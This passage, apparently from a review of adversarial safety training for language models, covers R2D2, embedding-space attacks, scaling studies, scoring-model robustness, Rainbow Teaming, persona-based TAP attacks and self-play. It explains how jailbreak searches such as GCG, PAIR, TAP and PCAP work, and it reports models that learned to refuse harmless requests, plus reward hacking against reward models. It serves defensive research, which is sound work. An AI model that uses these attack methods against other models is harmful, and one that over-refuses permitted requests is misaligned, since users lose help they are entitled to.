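Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ produces $t$ after the prompt $x$. The away loss makes the attacker's target string less likely, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, more likely. The third loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and is meant to keep the model useful. GCG performs the inner search in the worst-case objective, although five steps at a time may stop well short of the worst prompt.

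Mazeika and colleagues started from Mitral 7B before any instruction training. They compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from the same base and that has little resistance to harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two parts of the HarmBench benchmark: 200 standalone harmful requests and 100 that refer to an accompanying text. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's replies, and TAP is a branching version of PAIR.

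| Attack | Zephyr, standalone | R2D2, standalone | Zephyr, with context | R2D2, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 21.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 | 88.7 | 36.2 |
| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely on standalone requests and did well against AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. It barely helped against PAIR and TAP, which produce fluent text that looks nothing like a GCG suffix. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given conventional safety training, shows the opposite pattern. GCG succeeded against it on 34.5% of standalone requests, but PAIR on only 7.5% and TAP on 5.5%. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broad robustness may require training on several different attacks.

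The results for requests with context are more worrying. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these requests without an attack, but only 21% with a GCG suffix. A likely explanation is that the model learned in part to refuse any prompt with a strange suffix, which is much easier than learning which requests are harmful.

The natural comparison for the R2D2 model is Zephyr, as it was for robustness, and R2D2 scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested both models and reports 7.3 out of 10 for Zephyr and 5.7 for R2D2. Zephyr's training differed in other ways too, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap. Mazeika and colleagues compared their R2D2 model with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model instead, found scores of 6.0 and 6.5, and concluded that the method preserves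 general performance.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model often refuses harmless requests. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the imperative style of HarmBench's harmful ones, such as a request to explain how to bake a chocolate cake. Zephyr answered all of them, but R2D2 answered only 42.5%. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The model had apparently learned to associate the grammar of its training prompts with refusal.

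Standard ability benchmarks miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply in normal use. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports far fewer refusals on this measure from other R2D2-trained models, 14 from Llama 3 8B and 10 from Mistral 7B, so the details of training seem to matter a lot.

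### How robustness and refusal change during training

Testing only the finished model doesn't show when the false refusals appeared, or whether stopping earlier would have avoided them. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated R2D2 on Mistral 7B and tested the model at several points during training. They used the same pool size and number of steps as Mazeika and colleagues, but trained only a small set of added weights.

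They measured attack success on HarmBench's 400 text requests in two ways. In one, they generated GCG prompts once and replayed them against every saved version of the model. In the other, they generated new attacks against each version. They also counted refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and had three people rate answers to 60 ordinary requests. All figures are percentages.

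| Measure | R2D2, step 50 | R2D2, step 250 | R2D2, step 500 | Ordinary fine-tuning, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed GCG prompts | 0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 57.8 |
| Success of new GCG prompts | 0 | 41.5 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Success of new AutoDAN prompts | 0 | 15.8 | 27.0 | not tested |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 100 | 66.4 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary requests answered at least partly well | 0 | 63.3 | 86.7 | 100 |

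At step 50, the model resisted every attack because it refused everything, including all 60 ordinary requests. As it became useful again, the attacks began to work. There was no good point to stop training. At step 250, the model still refused two-thirds of the safe XSTest prompts, and new GCG prompts already succeeded 41.5% of the time. Someone who replayed only the fixed prompts would have seen an attack success rate of 3.5% and probably thought the defence was working.

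This run may have gone unusually badly. The R2D2 model that Mazeika and colleagues released held GCG to 5.5% on the same 400 requests after the same number of steps, and they also optimised the suffixes against the model they were testing. Lan and colleagues trained one model with one random seed, and they warn that the trajectory may depend on choices such as the added weights. Still, one would expect the early collapse into refusal, because refusing every prompt drives both adversarial losses close to zero and only the ordinary fine-tuning counteracts this.

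Lan and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that controls refusal. At each layer, they took the average difference between hidden states on harmful and safe prompts. They picked the layer and token position where adding or removing this difference had the strongest effect on refusal-related states and little effect on responses to safe prompts. Up to step 100, the best place was near layer 24 of the model's 32. By step 250, it had moved to the first layer.

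Removing three such directions from the hidden states at step 500 cut the success of the fixed GCG prompts from 25% to 0. But it also raised refusals on XSTest from 22.8% to 96.8% and reduced the share of ordinary requests that the model answered at least partly well from 86.7% to 38.3%. The model may have fallen back on refusing when it could no longer tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The researchers could not find an intervention that restored robustness without affecting ordinary answers.

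R2D2 also needed a lot of compute for a model of this size. The run took 187 GPU-hours, while ordinary fine-tuning took about two on a less powerful type of GPU.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Almost all of R2D2's computation goes into searching for actual tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid that search by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network. These numbers can change gradually, so an attacker can follow the gradient. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason later studies have turned to the approach, called continuous adversarial training. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, so training on them may not protect against attacks that a user could type.

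The attack starts from a harmful request $x$ and a harmful target response $t$. It adds a shift $\delta$ to the embeddings and repeats the update

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

ten times, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The shift to each token has to stay within a radius $\epsilon$, which the researchers set in proportion to the average size of the model's embeddings. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, in the previous section, looked for large shifts that leave a good response about as likely as before. The search here has the opposite purpose, because it looks for small shifts that make one particular bad response more likely.

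Xhonneux and colleagues tested two ways of training on these perturbations. One of them, CAT, uses the same three kinds of loss as R2D2 and trains on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. In early experiments, the away loss tended to dominate, and the model stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore added cut-offs that nearly switch off the away and toward losses once they are low enough.

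The other method, CAPO, uses no ordinary data. It measures how much more the attacked model favours the refusal $y$ over the harmful response $t$ than the original, unattacked model $f_{\theta_0}$ did:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(t\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, so training pushes $h$ toward a fixed margin of $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds this margin, which helps keep training from making the model ever more likely to refuse.

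Embedding attacks need much less compute than R2D2, but estimates of the difference depend on the settings assumed for R2D2. Improving one prompt in R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 20 for an embedding attack. For whole training runs, Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much compute as their methods. They assume that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps with 32 attack prompts per step, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps with eight. With those settings, the same calculation shows that R2D2 needs about 19 times as much compute as CAPO and 44 times as much as CAT. The difference between R2D2 and CAT is larger in running time. At the measured 3.2 seconds per weight update, CAT's 780 updates would take about 42 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2.

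Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the protection carries over to real text by attacking the models with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and other methods, using 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows scores before and after training. The attack columns give success rates in percent, and the last column gives the percentage of the 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests |
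|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100 → 100 |
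| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 97.5 → 95 |

GCG became much less successful against every model, so the protection carries over to real tokens. The perturbations were responsible for this drop. The same preference training without any attack lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. One gradient step per attack seemed to work about as well as ten, at least against GCG on Gemma.

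Protection against PAIR was less reliable. CAT did not help Phi-3-Mini and helped Mistral only a little, but it worked well for Zephyr, where PAIR's success rate fell to 10%. PAIR's success rate against the R2D2 model was 40% or 60% (the paper gives both figures). The test used only 40 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are large enough to take seriously.

Training lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 3.6 points on MMLU and by 0.2 to 1.8 points on MT-Bench. The drop on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, is more serious, and Guo and colleagues saw the same imbalance when they trained GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts. Zephyr's conversation was also slightly worse after CAT than after R2D2. False refusals were rarer than with R2D2, but Phi-3-Mini still answered only 65% of the harmless requests after CAT, and Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU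 questions.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that embedding attacks could also replace GCG as a test of robustness that takes less compute. Across several models, the loss under an embedding attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. This is weak evidence, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of that size with only four data points. Even models trained against embedding attacks all broke when the researchers removed the limit on how far an attack could shift the embeddings. That matters most for models with public weights, because only someone who runs the model themselves can alter its embeddings.

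### How model size changes the return

All of these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models might need less adversarial training, or benefit more from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this on models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used models turned into classifiers, for example to tell spam from legitimate email. An attack adds a few tokens to the text and succeeds if the model then misclassifies text it had classified correctly, so no judge model is needed.

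Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models built for research, to under 20% for the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within families of chat models, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the benefit of size in Qwen 2.5 models varied with the type of attack.

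Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

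Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study from July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues found that eight rounds made a model with 17.6 million parameters more robust than four rounds made one with 44.7 million, using slightly less compute. A larger model is therefore the better choice when attack examples are scarce, but a developer short of compute may do better to train a small model for longer.

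Larger models generalise better than small ones to some unfamiliar attacks, but not to all. Howe and colleagues trained models on GCG suffixes, then attacked them with the same algorithm, changing only the position of the adversarial tokens in the prompt. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected.

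In the 2024 version, models with more than 100 million parameters became much more resistant to GCG after training on random suffixes, while smaller ones did not. The researchers thought this kind of transfer might emerge with scale. In the 2025 version, however, small models gained more than large ones from training on random suffixes. The training procedure had changed between versions, so the first finding may have depended on details of the setup.

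Howe and colleagues also estimated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides keep doubling. Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of training, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from spam classifiers. The comparison also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, whereas the attacker has to use compute again for each new prompt.

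### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies three kinds of model that score text instead of writing it. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker sorts the best of them, and a reward model scores a chat model's responses during reinforcement learning. Attackers want a bad text to score well, for instance to put an advertisement at the top of the search results. An attack's success is easy to check because the researchers already know which text should score higher.

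They trained these models on several kinds of attack separately and then in combination. The attacks included HotFlip, which uses gradients to swap tokens much as GCG does. Others made small shifts to the embeddings, or inserted unrelated sentences or the search query itself into the text. In most cases, the training penalises the model if an altered text scores higher than the original. The first number in each cell below is ordinary performance on standard benchmarks, out of 100. The second is the percentage of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score.

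| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 57.0 / 31.2 | 61.5 / 21.1 | 63.3 / 2.33 |
| Token swaps (HotFlip) | 56.8 / 30.2 | 61.5 / 21.8 | 63.2 / 2.04 |
| Embedding shifts | 58.1 / 28.2 | 62.2 / 20.1 | 63.3 / 1.99 |
| Inserted content | 57.0 / 10.2 | 61.9 / 0.20 | 63.4 / 0.03 |
| Combination | 57.7 / 10.4 | 62.4 / 0.32 | 62.9 / 0.03 |

Ordinary performance mostly stayed level or improved, apart from small declines for some of the reward models. These results are much better than those for the chat models, and they agree with what Howe and colleagues saw in classifiers. The difference may be that a chat model can satisfy its adversarial losses by refusing everything, while a scoring model still has to rank good texts above bad ones. Learning to ignore irrelevant changes probably helps with that ranking.

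Training on HotFlip attacks improved robustness to token swaps much more in reward models than in retrievers. HotFlip's success rate against reward models fell from 95% to 68%, and the average number of edits it needed rose from 94 to 258. Against retrievers, it still succeeded every time, and the number of edits rose only from 16 to 18. These success rates are high partly because each attack could make up to 512 edits.

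More robust reward models also seemed to produce better chat models. During reinforcement learning, a chat model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and earn high scores for poor responses, which is called reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had been through the combined training. In one of the two settings they tried, a judge model preferred the second copy's responses in 46% of comparisons and the first copy's in 40%. In the other setting, the gap was about four points. The second copy also drifted less from the original model, which is consistent with less reward hacking, though neither result is a direct measure of it.

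Training on token swaps or embedding shifts gave rerankers very little protection against inserted content. Rerankers trained on token swaps were fooled by an inserted sentence 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than those with no adversarial training. Stronger training on simple edits, such as typos and duplicated words, tended to make sentence insertion more effective. Training on insertions cut the success rate of insertions to 0.2% but made rerankers slightly easier to fool with token swaps. Only combined training protected against both, and it was still weaker against HotFlip token swaps than training on HotFlip alone.

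## Training on a varied archive of attacks: Rainbow Teaming

Training on one kind of attack mostly protects a model against that kind, as R2D2 and the rerankers showed, so a developer needs many kinds. But a search that rewards only success tends to repeat one trick. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by making the search fill a grid of different attack types. Its results are dated, since they come from models released in 2023 and 2024, but newer methods still build on the design.

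### A grid with one attack in each cell

Rainbow Teaming is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and that differ from one another. It uses one function, $f(x)$, to measure how good a solution $x$ is, and another, $d(x)$, to assign it to a cell of a grid according to its features. For each cell $z$, the search looks for

$$x^*_z=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x).$$

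In the safety experiments, one axis of the grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings, emotional manipulation and historical scenarios. Rainbow Teaming compares a prompt only with others in the same cell, so a very successful role-play attack can't replace a mediocre attack that uses slang. The finished grid, called an archive, holds 100 prompts.

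In each iteration, the algorithm picks a random parent prompt from the archive and a target cell. Suppose the parent uses role play to ask about a break-in, and the target cell is for fraud and misspellings. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent to be about fraud, then rewrites the result with misspellings. If the new prompt shares too much wording with its parent, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise the defender answers it, and Llama 2 70B judges whether this answer is more harmful than the defender's answer to the prompt currently in the cell. The judge reads only the two answers and votes several times, with the order swapped. If the new answer is voted more harmful, the new prompt replaces the one in the cell.

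The choice of target cell favours cells whose current prompt works poorly. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and the algorithm samples cells with a weight that depends exponentially on this number. At Samvelyan and colleagues' setting, a cell scored 0 should be about 22,000 times as likely to come up as a cell scored 1. (Their published formula would favour the high scores instead, but this is probably just a missing minus sign.)

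In Rainbow Teaming, a judge decides which of two prompts keeps a cell by comparing the answers they produce. When the researchers used Llama Guard's score instead, the attacks did better on Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the search was partly finding prompts that fooled the classifier. The search also nearly stopped improving once the scores reached their maximum, whereas a judge comparing two answers can still pick the more harmful one.

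The filter for near-copies discards about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Removing it raised the share of prompts in the archive that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but it also raised their average overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search filled the grid with slightly edited copies of a few effective prompts. A full grid therefore doesn't guarantee a varied archive. The algorithm also doesn't check that each prompt has the style of its cell, because it assumes the rewriting model followed its instructions.

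Moving prompts between cells also helps. The search did worse when the algorithm wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one subject often needs only small changes to work for another.

### What a 92% success rate means

After 2,000 iterations, 92% of the prompts in the archives got unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, according to GPT-4. These figures are the share of cells for which the search ended with a working attack, after trying at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

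The search could also choose what to ask for within each risk category. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a harder test that required the attacker to obtain 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 7 of the behaviours according to the benchmark's classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard, both far below the earlier 92%. PAIR, using the same rewriting model and 2,000 prompts, did worse, succeeding on 1 and 11.

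On average, prompts found against one model worked about half as well on another, but this varied widely between pairs of models. Archives made against Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, while archives made against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. Attacks on a weak model don't have to be very good, so a developer who wants training data for a well-defended model probably has to search against that model or one at least as robust.

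### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the archives

For the training experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts. They used the archives from 12 runs for training and kept the other three for testing. They used Llama 2-chat 70B, with a system message written for the purpose, to generate a refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the prompt-refusal pairs.

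| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of held-out prompts (GPT-4) | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of held-out prompts (Llama Guard) | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

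After training, only about one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked. But these prompts came from the same kind of search as the training data, with the same grid, rewriting model and defender. The data was split by archive, so no run contributed prompts to both the training and test sets, but every risk category and attack style in the test set also appears in the training set.

The new search is a much better test. After another 2,000 iterations against the trained model, Rainbow Teaming found working prompts for 39% of the cells. This is a large improvement on the 92% it reached before training with the same number of iterations. The gap between 0.3% and 39% reflects the same problem that Lan and colleagues saw with R2D2, where replayed attacks made the defence look much stronger than it was. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and training to help further, but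 ran only one.

The result for PAIR is some evidence that the protection extends to other attacks. But PAIR seldom succeeded even before the training, so the result can't show much about how far the protection extends.

Both ability scores fell by less than a point after training, and Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that general abilities had not been harmed. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model that grades answers to ordinary requests, fell by half a point. They attribute this drop to training only on attacks and say that mixing in helpfulness data would "likely negate this effect", but they didn't test this.

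False refusals are a bigger worry, because every training example ended in a refusal and the experiment did not directly measure how often the model refused harmless requests. The small drop in helpfulness suggests that the model still answered most ordinary requests, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that resemble attacks. Ability tests can also miss these refusals, as they did with R2D2.

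*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) also supports mixing in ordinary data. It combined jailbreaks built from tactics seen in real use with a general instruction dataset. As the amount of safety data grew, the models became safer, and their general ability, measured on more than 15 tasks, did not decline. Training on both plain and disguised harmful requests gave the best protection.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming also helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

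### The same search outside safety

The grid can also have axes unrelated to harm. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. The axes were topic, question word (who, what, when or where) and length. The judge compared the model's answer with that of Llama 2-chat 70B, and a question counted as a success if it was factual and the larger model's answer was better. For example, the smaller model said the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise, while the larger one correctly answered Pequod.

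Reusing earlier finds helped here too. The search filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when the algorithm wrote every question from scratch, and its questions were more successful and more varied.

Samvelyan and colleagues did not train on these questions, and it is less clear that doing so would work. Llama 2 can already refuse, so training only has to make it refuse in more situations. A wrong answer about *Moby-Dick* may mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, in which case training on the right answer might teach it that one fact and little else. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from questions that their model could already answer. A developer would also have to check the larger model's answers, because the judge only picks the better of the two answers.

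Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, did train on attacks that a grid search found, but for a different task. A process reward model grades each step of a piece of reasoning, and developers use it to choose between solutions or as a reward in training. Each attack edits a correct solution to a mathematics problem so that the final answer is wrong, and it succeeds if the overall grade goes up. The grid had five kinds of edit and five sizes. Against one Qwen model, the edit that worked added plausible checking steps after the wrong answer, which raised the average grade per step.

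Shihab and Afrin trained the model on successful edits to one set of problems, then ran a new search on 54 other problems. The search succeeded on 8 of them before training and on 2 to 4 afterwards. The model also became better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. But the variety of the archive added no measurable benefit. Training on random edits, on edits from an exhaustive search, or on only the strongest edits worked at least as well, with the search succeeding on 2 of the 54 problems in each case. Training on clean data alone changed nothing, so the benefit came from training on attacks.

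All the successful edits in this experiment were of one kind, so there was little to gain from a varied archive. Jailbreaks come in many more kinds, and later experiments suggest that variety matters more for them than the number of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues' own experiment didn't test this, because they never compared their archives with 1,200 prompts from a less varied search.

Shihab and Afrin also show that a search can fill nearly the whole grid and still miss a severe failure. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they repaired every cell that the search had reached. The worst remaining failure was 62% as severe as the worst one at the start when 96% of cells had been repaired, and 15% as severe when 99.8% had been. Any missed cell could be the worst one, and in a real grid, each cell also contains many possible attacks that the search never tried.

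### Beyond a fixed grid

Rainbow Teaming requires a person to choose the categories in advance, and its archive holds only one prompt per cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell and collected 10,418 different prompts against one model, compared with 100 for the original method. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by their text instead of using a grid. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps the axes of risk and style but attacks agents that use tools, and judges an attack by the actions the agent takes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two axes to train specialised attackers by reinforcement learning.

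*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP; Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) varies its attacks by changing who the attacker pretends to be. It builds on TAP, the branching version of PAIR. A language model invents six personas, each with an age, a job, a life story and areas of expertise. Another model restates the harmful goal as something each persona might want. Each persona has its own TAP search, which uses two of twelve attack strategies, such as persuasion or splitting a request into parts. The searches run in parallel until one succeeds or all reach their limit.

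Morasso and colleagues tested PCAP on 50 harmful goals against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, PCAP succeeded on 97% of goals, compared with 58% for TAP. It found an average of 3.0 working prompts per goal, compared with 0.7 for TAP, but used 90 queries per goal instead of 56. PCAP compared less well with TAP when the attacker was a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B. It found about twice as many working prompts as TAP but needed more than four times as many queries.

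Adding only PCAP's strategy descriptions to TAP raised Llama's success rate by about 35 points, most of PCAP's total gain. The personas mainly increased the number of working prompts rather than the success rate. Morasso and colleagues also removed the part of TAP's instructions that gives the attacker a sentence the defender's reply should start with, which may have helped. With the sentence left in, PCAP with Granite 3.3 8B succeeded on 81% of goals, below TAP's 89%.

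PCAP's successful prompts covered more kinds of attack than TAP's, which relied heavily on role play. PCAP's successes were spread more evenly over the twelve strategies, partly because PCAP assigns strategies to personas at random and instructs the attacker to use them.

Morasso and colleagues then used 300 of the prompts to train adapters, small sets of added weights, for three other models. They trained the models to refuse each prompt and to name its forbidden goal and the strategies used, so that they would learn to recognise kinds of attack instead of memorising prompts. They tested the models on 400 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench and 400 ordinary requests from Dolly, a public set of instructions. The table shows refusals after the full 2,500 training steps, and the range of attack success rates when three different attackers reran PCAP.

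| Defender | Jailbreaks refused | Ordinary requests refused | Goals on which PCAP succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 36% → 99% | 2.0% → 8.5% | 100% → 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% → 86% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 100% → 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26% → 99% | 1.5% → 5.8% | 49–91% → 8–31% |

The first column shows what Morasso and colleagues call recall, and Granite's rise from 0.36 to 0.99 is one of their main results. An assistant that refuses one ordinary request in twelve would annoy a lot of people, though they describe the increase in false refusals as modest. Dolly is also an easy test, because its requests are a random sample of everyday instructions and weren't chosen to look dangerous. The rate would probably be higher on a set like XSTest. Morasso and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts and recommend adding harmless ones before deploying such a model.

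Longer training made Qwen refuse more ordinary requests without improving protection. After 100 steps, it refused 399 of the 400 jailbreaks and 17 ordinary requests. After 2,500 steps, it refused 396 jailbreaks and 23 ordinary requests.

A model's refusal rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks again poorly predicted how well it resisted a new search. Granite refused 99% of the HarmBench prompts, but PCAP still succeeded on a third to three-quarters of the goals, depending on the attacker. Llama refused 86%, and PCAP succeeded on almost every goal, although it needed roughly three to four times as many queries. Only Qwen became hard to attack, and it was already the most robust of the three before training.

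## Training attacker and defender together: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Samvelyan et al. and Morasso et al. each trained models on one collection of attacks, then searched again and found new attacks that worked. Self-play training makes this cycle continuous. An attacker and a defender learn at the same time, each against the latest version of the other, so an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. OpenAI used self-play to build GPT-Red, an automated attacker it announced in July 2026, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An earlier, much smaller academic experiment measured the effects on the defender in more detail.

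### Self-play with one small model

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a seed request from a public dataset. Half of the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public files. As the attacker, the model disguises a harmful seed or makes a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it responds to the rewritten request. Each role receives only the other's final text, not its reasoning.

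WildGuard, a classifier, then checks whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains points for giving a harmless response, refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses points for the opposites. The attacker's score is the reverse, so it can also win by provoking a needless refusal. The attacker earns extra points for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, which gives the defender a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

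Liu and colleagues motivate the design with a result from game theory. Let $A$ be the attacker's behaviour and $D$ the defender's. The score $r$ runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for unsafe responses and 0 for a bare refusal. The attacker writes a prompt $x$ to lower the average score, and the defender writes a response $y$ to raise it:

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0. The defender must therefore respond safely to every prompt at equilibrium.

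This guarantee is weak in practice because training may never reach an equilibrium, and a response counts as safe if the scoring model rates it safe. The experiment's rewards also differ from the theorem's, since the defender earns points for refusing a harmful request.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns of figures cover disguised requests, and the last shows the model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary chat. "Fixed attacks" means training only the defender, on an unchanging dataset of attacks. Some runs also included 30,000 ordinary examples with responses from the original model.

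| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play protected the model better than training on fixed attacks did, but it also made the model refuse a few more harmless requests. Without ordinary examples in the training data, both methods made the model much worse at conversation. Adding ordinary examples to self-play restored the model's chat win rate but raised the attack success rate by ten points.

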